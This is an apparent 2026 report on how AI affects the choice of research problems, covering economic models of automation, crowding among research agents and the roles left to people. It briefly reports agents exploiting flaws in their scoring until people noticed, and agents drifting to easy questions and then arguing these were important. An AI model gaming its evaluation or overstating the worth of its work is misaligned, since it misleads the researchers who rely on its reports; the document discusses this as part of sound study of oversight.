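The formula also leaves out the main benefit of good problem choice, because α counts questions without weighting them by importance. A team that quickly chose trivial questions would score as well as one that chose important ones just as quickly. One could add a fifth factor for the average worth of a result. Doubling that factor would be as good as doubling the speed of testing, and it might well take fewer resources.

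### Weak links

Combining tasks in a different way gives a much less hopeful result. A desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but people aren't 100 million times as productive. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the economist Charles Jones (2026) says this is because people must still decide "what matrix to invert, what hypothesis to test". He calls the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". According to Agrawal and colleagues, Jones finds that even unlimited automation of all cognitive labour, which accounts for about a third of GDP, would raise output by only 50%.

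The result depends on how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If tasks that account for a share *s* of the economy become infinitely productive and everything else stays the same, output is multiplied by

(1 − *s*)^(σ/(σ − 1))

With *s* = 1/3 and σ = 0.5, the exponent is −1, and output is multiplied by 1/(2/3) = 1.5. This is Amdahl's law again, with a third of the job taking no time and two-thirds taking as long as before. Other values of σ give very different answers:

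| σ | Increase in output |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 19% |
| 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.8 | about 400% |
| 1 | unlimited |

A product like α × β × γ × δ corresponds to σ = 1, which is the other reason it has no ceiling. Jones and Tonetti use σ = 0.3 as their main estimate for the economy in *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026). Part of their evidence is that computers' share of business income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% now, even though computing power grew vastly. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would probably have spent a growing share on it. But this evidence is about whole industries, and nobody has a comparable estimate for the stages of research.

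The 50% also assumes that the other two-thirds of the economy doesn't change. But AI might design better robots, or people might move from cognitive work into the tasks that remain. Jones and Tonetti allow automation to spread in this way. In their simulation, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern. If the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry, incomes become infinite around 2060, but only once machines have taken over the last weak links. The blogger Bayesian Investor objects in *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) that automation will happen sooner than Jones imagines, and expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, whereas Jones's fastest scenario has 13%.

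Jones and Tonetti also estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, 87% of their productivity growth since then would not have happened. Improving machines that already do a task well adds little, because other tasks limit the result. By the same reasoning, a laboratory whose agents already write most of its code may gain more from help with another stage of research than from faster coding.

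If choosing problems is one of these weak links and takes up 5% of a laboratory's costs, then with σ = 0.5, choosing infinitely fast would raise output by about 5%. But good prioritisation mainly helps by making all the later work worth more, just as the AI ranking made every test more productive. Jones and Tonetti's equation has a separate term that multiplies the combined output of all tasks, and choosing better problems is more like raising that term. A laboratory can therefore use the cost of choosing to estimate what it could save by choosing faster, but that cost is a poor guide to what it would gain by choosing better. That gain is also limited by the number of good candidates. If only 10 of the 1,000 are good, even a perfect ranking can find only those 10.

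### When many teams choose at once

One team does best by choosing the top-ranked approach to a problem, but ten teams can do better if some of them choose a lower-ranked one. Suppose approach A works with probability 0.6 and approach B with probability 0.4, independently, and one team is enough to find out whether an approach works. If all ten teams choose A, they solve the problem with probability 0.6. If some of them choose B instead, they all fail only if both approaches fail, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, so the chance of a solution rises to 0.76.

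The philosopher Philip Kitcher calls this the division of cognitive labour. He argued that competition for credit can lead scientists to a good division. Suppose there is a prize for making each approach work, shared by the teams that took it. With ten teams on A, each can expect 0.06 of a prize, whereas a team that switched to B could expect 0.4. Teams would keep switching until six were on A and four on B, when each could expect 0.1. Ten copies of an AI model working for the same laboratory don't compete for credit in this way, so nothing makes them split between approaches unless somebody tells them to.

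Spreading teams out isn't always better. If A needs ten teams to work, moving half of them to B wastes the work of the five that stay. Spreading out also helps less if A and B tend to fail for the same reason.

### Do AI agents crowd together?

There is good evidence that they do. *Athanor* (2026) describes four agents that spent several days improving a language model with further training. Within the first hour, all four had chosen the same public collection of reasoning examples as their largest source of data, and none had run a controlled comparison with another source. Of the 447 datasets available, they looked at 43 and used 27. After 36 hours, one agent noticed that every model the team had trained was based on the same collection. The agents tried to diversify and failed, and by the fourth day all of them were refining a single model.

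Some of this was reasonable, because agents should build on a teammate's success. But they had agreed on the data before anyone had much success to copy, which suggests they had the same initial judgement.

Crowding also appears when agents work separately. Averroes Labs, which studies how AI agents choose research, asked 120 agents to each pick an AI safety project. Fantl (2026) reports in *Dear autonomous researcher* that their choices were as crowded as if they had split evenly over about 60 projects, and that people spread out far more. When the agents used a weighted random draw, the equivalent number rose to about 890 projects. This number can exceed 120 if it measures how rarely two agents pick the same project. An agent choosing from 60 equally popular projects would share its choice with about two of the other 119 agents on average, while most agents choosing from 890 would have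 a project to themselves.

To make the draw, the agent divides its field into five to ten options, lists two or three example projects under each, and weights each option by how much promising work it contains. It then picks one with a random number generator and repeats the process within that option until it reaches a single project. The random number generator was essential, because agents that listed options and then took their favourite were not clearly more spread out than agents with no help.

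An agent also can't make up a random number. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026) includes an exploratory experiment with groups of GPT-6 Sol agents that had all read the same note. The groups made worse collective choices when the agents reasoned first, but the effect disappeared when each agent had its own private identifier.

Averroes Labs could not measure the cost of sending agents to projects they consider second best. The example with A and B gives a rough idea of when it is worth paying. Suppose each team independently picks A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4:

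| Number of teams | Chance of a solution if all choose A | If each team draws |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.76 |

A team working alone should choose A. But even two teams do slightly better by choosing at random, and ten do almost as well that way as if somebody had assigned each team its choice. An agent therefore needs some idea of how many others are working on the same problem.

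Getting agents to use the draw is a separate problem. Averroes Labs put its advice in a letter on the web and tested about 50 versions on some 5,300 agents. When Fantl and his colleagues changed only the title to match what the agents were searching for, the share of GPT-6 Astra agents that followed the advice rose from 4 of 20 to 15 of 16. Agents often ignored the letter if it gave them an order. In 221 trials, no OpenAI agent doing a literature review opened it. A lab that runs its own agents can avoid these problems by putting the instructions in their prompts.

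### Other ways to spread agents out

A laboratory can also assign research directions to its agents, which helped the nine agents that Wen and colleagues studied. *A Society of Researchers* (2026) describes a larger version called Research City, in which some ten thousand agents have done research. Some have the role of maverick, follower or sceptic. Groups of agents submitted about 150 proposals, AI judges scored them, and a few dozen became projects without human intervention. The judge of boldness gave scores about twelve points lower than the judges of method and value. Either the agents proposed little that was bold, despite the mavericks, or the judge was too harsh.

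If results can be scored, a laboratory can spread its agents across several approaches and then concentrate them on whichever does best. *Fork-and-Flush* (Papailiopoulos, 2026) found that separate runs of the same agent often got stuck at very different scores, and that more computing did little to close the gaps. Its remedy is to periodically split a run into several parallel ones, each with the same files but a new conversation, and later continue from the best. Across 13 research and engineering tasks, this scored 66% higher than a single run with the same computing power, and 44% higher than running the agent several times and keeping the best result. This is one of the few direct measurements of what better allocation is worth, though it applies to tasks that somebody has already defined and can score.

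Variety doesn't help if all the options are poor. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) studied Station, an environment where six agents built on three companies' models choose their own directions within a broad question. The agents tended to drift towards questions that were easy to investigate and then argue that these were important. Du and Chung added a supervising agent that held each of the others to its proposal for a fixed period, and made all of them stop regularly to reassess their work.

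In one task, the agents investigated whether a program that had learned to solve box-pushing puzzles planned ahead. They rediscovered 76% of a published paper's findings with these additions, and 58% without them. There were only three runs of each version, but the difference suggests that agents can lose a lot by changing direction too easily. Alon's advice to switch when a better problem turns up assumes the researcher can tell a better problem from an easier one. The agents also made 24 proposals that went beyond the paper's findings, and one of its authors rated three-quarters of them 1 or 2 out of 5.

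Larger groups don't seem to solve this. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (Tang and Yang, 2026) reports that 219,655 ideas generated with five language models and five agent systems were more concentrated than human papers in the same areas. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes 936 agents from 35 laboratories that shared a preprint server for twelve weeks. The agents checked results reliably when they ran the code but produced few new ideas, even though people at each laboratory had set the topics. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reports that the agents' research was rigorous but needed human guidance.

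Agents vary more in how they study an assigned question. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) compared statistical analyses by AI agents with analyses by human social scientists. In about 857,000 pairings of an AI analysis with a human one, no pair matched on all 174 decisions about method. The agents' designs were diverse, although their conclusions converged. Crowding may therefore do the most damage in the choice of question.

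### Does AI narrow what scientists study?

In most research, people still choose the problems, with some help from AI, and they too may crowd into the same topics. Hao, Xu, Li and Evans studied 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences from 1980 to 2024. According to Agrawal and colleagues' summary of the results, scientists who used AI published three times as many papers as those who didn't, received nearly five times as many citations, and led projects 1.4 years earlier. But research that used AI covered a 4.6% narrower range of topics, and the papers that cited it engaged 22% less with one another.

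These are correlations, and ambitious scientists in fields with plenty of data may be more likely to adopt AI. Even if AI caused the narrowing, it may be efficient for scientists to concentrate on problems they can now solve. But the field would suffer if they all chose A and nobody tried B. An individual scientist has little reason to worry about this, because she gets the extra papers and citations while the harm is spread across the whole field.

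Kusumegi and colleagues looked at a more recent period, 2018 to 2024, and found that searching with AI was associated with drawing on more diverse earlier work. This doesn't necessarily contradict the narrowing, because a scientist can cite a wider range of sources while working on the same few topics as everyone else.

The effect may depend on how capable the AI is, according to a model in *A Quest for AI Knowledge* by the economist Joshua Gans (2025). The model treats questions as points on a line, where nearby questions tend to have similar answers. If two neighbouring known results are a distance *X* apart, the uncertainty about a question between them, at distance *d* from one, is *d*(*X* − *d*)/*X*. This is zero at both ends and reaches *X*/4 in the middle. Doctors, engineers and other users act on an answer only if the uncertainty is low enough. If they accept an uncertainty of up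 to 1, they can use the answers to all questions in a gap up to 4 wide, but not those in the middle of a wider gap.

In this model, AI perfectly fills gaps between known results, as long as the gaps are within its range. If researchers know the effects of a drug at 10 mg and 50 mg, AI can work out the effect at 30 mg but not at 100 mg. Scientists are rewarded for making knowledge more useful, so they have a reason to leave gaps that AI can fill. Suppose a scientist without AI would aim for a discovery 6 units beyond what is known. If AI can fill gaps of up to 1 unit, she ignores it. If it can fill gaps of up to 5, she may aim for 5 instead, because everything in between becomes usable with certainty. If it can fill gaps of up to 8, she aims for 8.

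So moderately capable AI can make research less novel, while more capable AI makes it more novel. Gans regards the middle-stage decline in novelty as efficient because users get more reliable answers in return. He also argues that scientists without AI choose less novel work than would be best for society, and that AI with a long enough range could correct this.

The model is theoretical, and Gans doesn't estimate which stage any field has reached. The narrowing that Hao and colleagues found is consistent with the middle stage, but it could also have come from scientists following the data or one another. Gans also assumes that AI only fills gaps between known results and that people make all the distant discoveries. This was a reasonable simplification in early 2025, but it is less reasonable now that AI agents have proved results mathematicians had sought for decades.

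## Does human judgement gain or lose value as AI improves?

Cheap AI agents should make good judgement more valuable, because choosing well is worth more to a laboratory that can run more experiments. People's judgement won't necessarily become more valuable, because AI might supply the judgement as well. People gain in some economic models and lose in others, depending mainly on which parts of the work the economists assume machines can do.

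### Spotting the next improvement

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, model a person who works with a tool for thinking, such as a computer. They distinguish skill at carrying out the work from two kinds of judgement. *Opportunity judgement* is the ability to notice that something is worth starting or improving. *Payoff judgement* is the ability to know what to do in a given situation. A biologist uses opportunity judgement when she notices an odd result worth following up, and payoff judgement when she decides what to do about a promising compound that turns out to be toxic.

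In the simplest version of the model, a person improves a piece of work in rounds. In each round she spots a possible improvement with probability γ. If she spots one, she makes it, gains M after subtracting the cost of her effort, and goes on to the next round. If she doesn't, the work ends. The expected value V of the whole process is therefore γ(M + V), which rearranges to

V = γM/(1 − γ)

Someone with γ = 0.5 makes one improvement on average, so V = M. Someone with γ = 0.9 makes nine, so V = 9M. A tool that doubles M without improving either person's judgement adds M for the first person and 9M for the second, who is the better judge.

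By contrast, the tool helps people more if they are less skilled at execution. In the paper's worked example, a person half as skilled at carrying out improvements gets twice as much help from the tool in each round. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that inequality can fall at first, as the tool makes up for weak execution, and then rise as differences in judgement come to matter more. This pattern occurs only if people differ enough in execution to begin with. Benzell and Myers (2026), in *Automation Experiments and Inequality*, find the same fall and rise in many versions of a different model.

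Better AI can make payoff judgement more valuable, but it may not if people respond by putting in less effort. Suppose the right treatment is worth 100 to a patient and the wrong one does 50 worth of harm. If AI raises the accuracy of a diagnosis from 70% to 90%, the average value of acting on it rises from 55 to 85. That adds an average of 30 per patient for a doctor who always knows a treatment for the condition, and 6 for one who knows a treatment in a fifth of cases. But doctors with AI may put less effort into the diagnosis. If accuracy ends up back at 70%, the AI only saves both doctors some work, and is worth no more to the one with better payoff judgement.

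### When AI spots improvements too

These results assume that the tool doesn't change γ. This assumption is reasonable for computer-aided design, where the software draws what the designer has thought of. But research agents also suggest what to do next, as Robin did when it recommended measuring gene activity.

Suppose an AI system spots an improvement in 95% of rounds, and the work ends only when neither the AI nor the person spots one. What the person adds then depends on whether the two tend to miss the same things. The table gives the value of the work in multiples of M:

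| | No person | Person with γ = 0.5 | Person with γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| AI whose misses are unrelated to the person's | 19 | 39 | 199 |
| AI that spots everything the person would | 19 | 19 | 19 |

If the AI and the person miss different things, the better judge adds 180M, twenty times what she could produce alone, but if the AI spots everything she would, she adds nothing. Most real projects would run out of improvements long before they were worth 199M, but she would still add more in the first case than in the second. AI can be better than people at spotting opportunities and still make their judgement more valuable, as long as they notice things it doesn't.

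Evidence about this overlap is limited. The AI proposals that Zhong and colleagues collected seldom matched what people went on to do, but most of the unmatched ones seemed weaker, so they may not be good opportunities that people missed. Someone also has to tell good suggestions from bad, and people often do this badly when the AI is better at the task than they are.

Agrawal and colleagues also consider when a firm would replace the person entirely. They assume that an automated system's judgement is fixed before the task begins and is never better than a person's. If the person has γ = 0.9 and the system keeps 90% of that, its γ is 0.81. V then falls by more than half, from 9M to 4.3M, because the work ends sooner. They conclude that better tools may make full automation less attractive, since people with good judgement can do so much with them.

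The same formula gives the opposite answer if the machine is slightly better. A system with γ = 0.95 would produce 19M without any help, more than twice as much as the person. The formula's assumption that machine judgement is fixed suits software that follows preset rules, but is harder to apply to the agents in TasteVal, which changed their approach as results came in.

### The last task

AI can also make a person more valuable by taking over most of her job. Dario Amodei has suggested that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone will do the other 10%. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) describes how this could happen in a model where the qualities of a worker's tasks multiply, so doing one task badly spoils the whole product. Economists call this O-ring production, after the faulty seal that led to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. When machines take over some of the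 tasks, the worker can spend more time on the rest and do them better, which Gans and Goldfarb call the "focus" mechanism.

A simplified example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a researcher chooses a problem, designs an experiment, runs it and writes it up. The quality of each task equals the share of her day she spends on it, and her output is the product of the four qualities. If she divides the day equally, her output is 0.25⁴, or about 0.004. If machines then take over the last three tasks at the same quality of 0.25, she can spend the whole day choosing the problem. The quality of that task rises to 1, and output quadruples to 0.25³, or about 0.016, even though the machines do their tasks no better than she did.

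If a machine of the same quality also chose the problem, output would fall back to 0.004. Replacing her would pay only if she cost more than the lost output was worth. As machines improve, the comparison changes. In multiples of her original output:

| Quality of the machines | Output if she chooses the problem | Output if a machine chooses | What she adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
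| 0.5 | 32 | 16 | 16 |
| 0.75 | 108 | 81 | 27 |
| 0.9 | 187 | 168 | 19 |
| 0.99 | 248 | 246 | 2.5 |

Her contribution rises until the machines reach a quality of 0.75, then falls because a machine can do the last task nearly as well as she can. If her pay stayed at the value of her original output and the last machine cost nothing, replacing her would become profitable once machines reached a quality of about 0.996. If she had negotiated 15 times as much pay, the threshold would be about 0.93. High pay made even a slow power loom worth inventing, and it could make a mediocre problem-choosing machine worth buying. These figures also assume that the price of research stays the same however much is produced. If the price fell, as it did for cloth, she would add less value.

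Growiec (2021), in *Automation, Partial and Full*, reaches a similar conclusion about whole economies. When machines take over some steps of a complex task, demand for human work on the remaining steps rises, but once they take over every step, demand for human work falls. Just before full automation, a worker's pay could rise or fall, as Gans explains in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, because her contribution may still be growing while the employer's alternative to her is also improving.

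Jobs may also change suddenly. In the example, handing one task to a machine of quality 0.25 multiplies output by 2.4, and handing over two multiplies it by 4. Automating two tasks might therefore be profitable even when automating one is not. Alex Imas argues in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that companies have more reason to automate a job completely if it consists of few tasks, because bringing AI into an existing organisation is expensive. A researcher whose only remaining task is choosing problems has such a job, and she may be most productive shortly before her employer finds it worthwhile to replace her.

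The example also depends on work continuing to improve with the time spent on it, which may not be true of choosing problems. A lawyer who has more time for strategy will probably do it better, but a researcher who thinks about a problem for eight hours may not choose much better than one who thinks for two. The researcher may be limited by a lack of experience of how such choices turn out, which more time to think won't provide. In that case she would gain little from focusing on one project, but she could choose problems for four projects a day instead of one. Her judgement would still become more valuable, though the laboratory would need fewer people like her unless it ran more projects.

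### Experts and AI agents

AI also affects the most and least knowledgeable researchers differently. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) models firms in which less knowledgeable people attempt problems and ask an expert about the ones they can't solve. A person's knowledge is the share of problems she can solve. Every request takes up some of the expert's time, even if she doesn't know the answer. *Autonomous* AI can attempt problems and give advice, while *non-autonomous* AI can only give advice.

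Suppose each request takes the expert half as long as it takes a worker to attempt a problem. The table gives people's pay when autonomous AI is plentiful and human knowledge is spread evenly from zero to complete, with each solved problem worth 1:

| Problems the person can solve | No AI | AI solves 42.5% | AI solves 85% | AI solves 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.58 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
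| 95% | 1.31 | 1.83 | 1.33 | 0.95 |
| None | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.48 |

An expert who can solve every problem has time for two requests per period and earns 2 by solving both. As AI agents improve, she can support more of them, but she still answers only two requests and earns 2. An expert who can solve 95% of problems gains a lot from mediocre agents but loses that gain as they improve. When agents can solve 85% of problems themselves, they send her only the hardest 15%, and a third of those are too hard for her. When agents can solve as much as she can, she can't help them and earns only what she could produce alone.

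Even very skilled people can therefore see their pay fall. Only those who can solve every problem keep their gains as AI improves, and Ide and Talamàs find that even they lose if AI can solve every problem too. The least skilled people lose at first because AI competes with them for routine work, but later gain because it can also give them good advice.

Non-autonomous AI affects these groups differently. It doesn't compete with people for routine work, and its advice costs almost nothing because the AI has no other use. If AI could solve 85% of problems but only gave advice, a person who knew nothing would earn 0.85, twice as much as with autonomous AI. The most knowledgeable people would earn less than with autonomous AI because they would have no agents to do routine work for them. Total output would also be lower. Giving a laboratory's junior staff a chatbot may therefore narrow the gap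 between them and its leading scientists, while giving the leading scientists a team of agents may widen it.

The model assumes there are more problems worth attempting than people and agents to attempt them. It doesn't explain where those problems come from, so its results are about the value of solving problems rather than choosing them. If computing power became so plentiful that problems ran short, everyone less knowledgeable than the AI would be out of work. Someone who could find new problems worth solving would then be very valuable, unless AI could do that too. Anthropic already has more ideas than it can pursue, but it may not have many good ones.

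### Questions far from existing knowledge

People might keep their advantage longest on unfamiliar questions. *Genius on Demand* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) compares routine workers, who apply existing knowledge, with geniuses, who work out new answers from first principles. Both do worse on questions further from existing knowledge, but routine workers soon become useless. AI geniuses can answer the same questions as human geniuses, but their costs rise faster than humans' as questions get further from what is known.

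Suppose a perfect answer is worth 1. On a question close to what is known, a human genius might produce 0.99 after costs, AI 0.98 and a routine worker 0.75. On a question far from what is known, they might produce 0.75, 0.5 and nothing. If there are few human geniuses and any number of AI ones, a manager who wants the most value will give the distant questions to the human geniuses and the rest to AI. Routine workers will keep their jobs for a while because organisations are slow to change, but all of those jobs will eventually go to AI unless it is quite inefficient.

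The best researchers get the most novel questions, but they may add less than before. Without AI, nobody else could have answered the distant question, so the human genius added 0.75. With AI, she adds only the 0.25 by which she beats it. If AI became as efficient as she is, she would add nothing at any distance. The model excludes, by assumption, AI that is more efficient than she is.

Some evidence supports the idea that people do relatively better far from existing knowledge, since the agents in *rTaste* and TasteVal mostly built on known work. But so did the human experts in TasteVal, and the mathematical results of 2026 show that AI can get far from known work once it has a target. The model also depends on a manager who can tell how far each question is from existing knowledge and decide who should answer it. That is a form of prioritisation, and the model doesn't specify who would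 be best at it.

### Dropping people from steps they do better

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) shows why AI might take over even steps that people do better. AI can carry out several steps in a row, called a chain, and a person then checks only the last one. Giving a middle step back to a person means stopping the chain and adding another check.

Their example is a data scientist who defines a question, finds data, analyses it, drafts a report and presents the findings. Suppose she needs 30 minutes to check a report, and AI gets the analysis and the report right 80% of the time. If AI starts again after each failure, she spends an average of 30/0.8, or 37.5, minutes checking. Finding the data herself takes another 10 minutes, for a total of 47.5. Checking data that AI had found would take her 15 minutes, so finding the data, taken alone, should stay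 with her.

But AI could also find the data, then do the analysis and write the report. If it finds the right data 90% of the time, the whole chain works 72% of the time, and she spends about 42 minutes (30/0.72) checking reports. That is less than 47.5 minutes, so AI takes over finding the data, even though she does it more reliably. Demirer and colleagues point out that such changes can come abruptly. Small improvements in AI may have little effect until one makes a longer chain worthwhile, and then AI takes over several steps at once.

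By the same arithmetic, AI could also replace her in choosing the question. Suppose she needs an hour to choose a good question, while AI picks a good one only half the time. If she chose it herself, she would spend about 102 minutes in total on choosing the question and checking reports. If AI chose, she would spend about 83 minutes checking reports, including the ones on bad questions. Using AI would save her time even if its judgement were much worse than hers, because checking the extra reports would take less time than choosing a question.

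However, this works only if the final check catches bad questions as well as bad analysis, since an error-free report can still answer a question that nobody needed to ask. Failed attempts also have to be cheap, which rules out large training runs. Chaining therefore threatens people's role in choosing small experiments more than their role in choosing research programmes. An employer who ignored this difference might still hand both roles to AI.

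Demirer and colleagues tested the idea with a database of job tasks and records of how people use Claude. As chaining predicts, AI was more likely to carry out a step if it also carried out the neighbouring steps. But the records don't include the order in which people do the steps, so the researchers had a GPT model generate it.

Taking steps away from people also has drawbacks. Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job* gives the example of a radiologist who reads a scan better if she has already spoken to the patient. Research may work similarly. According to Alon, better problems turn up when experiments fail, and someone who reads only the final report might never notice them. Chaining could then lower a person's γ, which the bicycle for the mind model treats as fixed. Banks and regulators also want to know whom to blame when something goes wrong, which gives firms another reason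 to leave some tasks with people.

### Judgement or material for it

In these models, whether human judgement gains or loses value depends largely on whether AI also supplies judgement. If AI supplies only code, experimental results and predictions, people with good judgement become more valuable because they have more and better material to work with. They have little to add if AI also decides what to do with that material and notices nearly everything that people would.

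Anthropic argues that research will accelerate even if AI never acquires taste. In the formula, M would rise while γ would still depend on people, so researchers with good taste would become more valuable than ever. If AI did acquire taste, research would accelerate further, but those researchers might become unnecessary. We therefore can't infer from a forecast of faster research whether their judgement will gain or lose value.

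Most of the evidence so far comes from tools that supplied material. Microsoft's Kinect, a cheap motion-sensing camera, gave researchers a ready-made machine-vision system. Specialists in machine vision then published less, while generalists who could see new uses for the system benefited more, according to a study by Teodoridis that Agrawal and colleagues cite. In an experiment by Roldán-Monés at a university debating competition, an AI tool made weaker debaters clearer, but it improved the credibility and refutations of stronger ones. That suggests the tool replaced skill at expression and added to skill at argument, although the experiment did not measure the two separately.

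A 2024 paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at MIT, should carry no weight because MIT disowned it in 2025, saying it had no confidence in the data. Toner-Rodgers had reported that AI helped the best materials scientists most because they were better at judging its suggestions. This seemed to be more direct evidence, and Ide and Talamàs cited the paper in support of their model.

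The evidence from Kinect and the debating competition is also of limited use for predicting the years ahead, because neither tool was much of a match for a person with good judgement. Chess has already moved past that stage. Good players could improve on the early engines' moves, but later engines left them little to correct.

Research may go through these phases at different times for different kinds of judgement. AI has improved much faster at choosing experiments than at choosing problems. If that continues, skill at steering a project could lose value first, while skill at choosing problems gains value because agents need less steering to work on them. Many researchers have both skills, so one part of their work could become more valuable while another becomes less valuable.

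## Which roles would people keep if AI chose better?

Suppose AI also becomes better than any expert at forecasting and ranking research problems. Letting people overrule its ranking might then lead to worse choices, as it seems to have done in hiring. But people could still set the aims of research, check its results, answer for its consequences, and own and benefit from it. They could also do some research because they value human work. None of these roles requires forecasting better than a machine, though each could shrink or become a formality.

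Much of the recent debate comes from mathematicians, because AI has gone further in their field than in most others. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who doesn't expect that if he proves another theorem, it will be "because I'm actually needed to prove it".

### Setting aims

Mark Braverman of Princeton University argues in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (2026) that mathematicians should decide what they want to happen to their field instead of asking what will happen to it. He writes that they seldom had to defend the value of their work in the past, because anyone who proved a very hard theorem had usually done something important. Now that machines can prove hard theorems on demand, a theorem's difficulty is a poor guide to its importance. Most theorems have no direct practical use, so they matter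 only because people value them. AI can help people explore the options, he argues, but it "cannot decide what matters to *us*".

Critics call this moving the goalposts. Braverman replies that moving them is part of a mathematician's job, just as an appraiser wouldn't be cheating by lowering the price of gold if somebody discovered how to make it cheaply.

His argument doesn't depend on AI having any particular weakness. A machine might predict perfectly which theorems mathematicians would value, but that wouldn't give it the authority to overrule them if they changed their minds.

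The argument works best in pure mathematics, where the people who do the research are also most of its audience. The value of a cancer drug, however, depends on patients and the public that pays for it. If people kept only the role of setting aims, patients and taxpayers might have a better claim to that role than medical researchers, so it could last without providing many research jobs.

Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, expect mathematicians to move away from an "ownership culture", in which they earn standing by proving and publishing results first. The authors want judgement, communication and stewardship of a shared culture to count for more. Mathematicians would, for example, interpret what AI produces and repair errors in the existing literature. Etingof and Gerovitch also expect them to formulate and prioritise questions, even if people no longer make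 much difference to the proofs. They concede that AI may eventually be better at formulating and prioritising questions too. But they think the point of finding truths is partly to expand human understanding, and that people will have to interpret mathematics for other people.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh makes a related distinction in *A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress* (2026). On a "checklist" view, mathematics progresses when somebody solves one of the problems people have designated as major. On her alternative view, progress is open-ended and depends partly on what people want from mathematics. AI could solve every problem on any checklist, but somebody would still have to decide what belongs on the next one.

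The main threat to this role is that people may adopt whatever aims AI proposes. Suppose a funding panel asks an AI system for ten research directions and picks three. Students train in those three, become experts, join the panel, and ask the system for ten more. People still make every decision, but their tastes increasingly come from what the system proposed earlier.

This isn't necessarily bad, since researchers have always got many of their aims from teachers and colleagues. It becomes a problem if they can no longer tell when to reject a suggestion. Braverman says that a community can be a credible judge of value only if many of its members actively do the work. If AI did nearly all of it, people might keep the right to set aims but lose the experience they need to set good ones.

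A funder could measure part of the AI's influence on panels by having some panels write down their priorities before seeing its proposals and others afterwards. A large difference between the two groups' priorities would show that the AI was influencing the panels, but not whether its influence was good.

### Checking results

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced in four pages that, working with Claude, he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. According to *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026), the formal proof was a 17-million-line archive in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Reading it at one line every ten seconds, for 2,000 hours a year, would take more than 23 years.

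People only need to check that the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. The computer can check the proof, which is a far longer job. In this part of mathematics, people could stop doing most of the checking without making the results less reliable.

Nothing similar exists for most other findings. Even in mathematics, a computer can't confirm that a new concept is worth having. Goedecke (2026) illustrates this in *AI is breaking our proxies for expertise* by inventing the "Goedecke set", the numbers whose digits add up to a prime. The definition is clear, but there is no obvious reason to care about the set. Finding out which concepts are useful can take years or decades.

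An AI could also evaluate open-ended findings, and might be more accurate than a person on average. But if the evaluator is a copy of the model that did the research, it may make the same mistakes. It may also reward work that exploits a flaw in the scoring. Some of Anthropic's agents exploited such flaws until people noticed. People therefore have a reason to keep doing some of the evaluation themselves, even if they are slower and usually less accurate.

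Reviewers would struggle to keep up with the agents' results, as people at Anthropic already do with Claude's code. Suppose agents produce 200 results a week and a reviewer has time to examine 20 properly. If she has to sign off all 200, she can give each about a tenth of the time it needs. It is easiest to approve anything that looks normal, and after a few months without a disaster she will probably look even less closely. One Anthropic employee says that on days when everything breaks, they realise they have "no idea what I've been up to anymore".

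It might be better for the reviewer to check a random sample than to check everything. If 10 of the 200 results each week are wrong and she examines 20, she will find one bad result a week on average. The other nine will get through, but over several months she will get a fair idea of the error rate, and the laboratory can stop the agents if it rises. Her job would be more like an auditor's than a referee's. She could keep doing it even if the volume of research grew greatly, but only if she can still recognise a wrong result when she examines it carefully, and she may not be able to as the research gets harder for people to understand.

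### Answering for outcomes

When research goes wrong, someone usually has to explain what happened and bear the consequences. Many medical journals follow the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). In *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, the committee states that authorship implies responsibility and accountability for published work. It added a section on AI in January 2026 that, according to Enago's *ICMJE 2026 Revised Recommendations*, bars AI tools from authorship because they can't take responsibility. The journal publisher Longwoods has adapted the committee's rules in *Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Technology*, which makes people responsible for any submitted material that involved AI.

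American patent law also requires inventors to be human, as the US Patent and Trademark Office reaffirmed in *Revised inventorship guidance for AI-assisted inventions* (2025). The Office applies the same legal standard whether or not the inventor used AI. That standard is conception, which roughly means having the idea for the invention. The guidance treats AI systems as "analogous to laboratory equipment", according to Jones Day's *USPTO Revises Guidance on AI-Assisted Inventorship* (2025).

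Pope Leo XIV gave a moral reason for such rules in a speech to AI scientists and other experts on 30 October (*Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, 2026). He warned that granting AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility and leave people who are harmed confronting a faceless entity. He wants human oversight of decisions about life, freedom and the use of force to be effective, informed and responsible. He also called for institutions that would let people examine and challenge decisions about AI and get redress for harm.

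These reasons apply however capable AI becomes. A better forecast doesn't tell an injured patient whom to sue.

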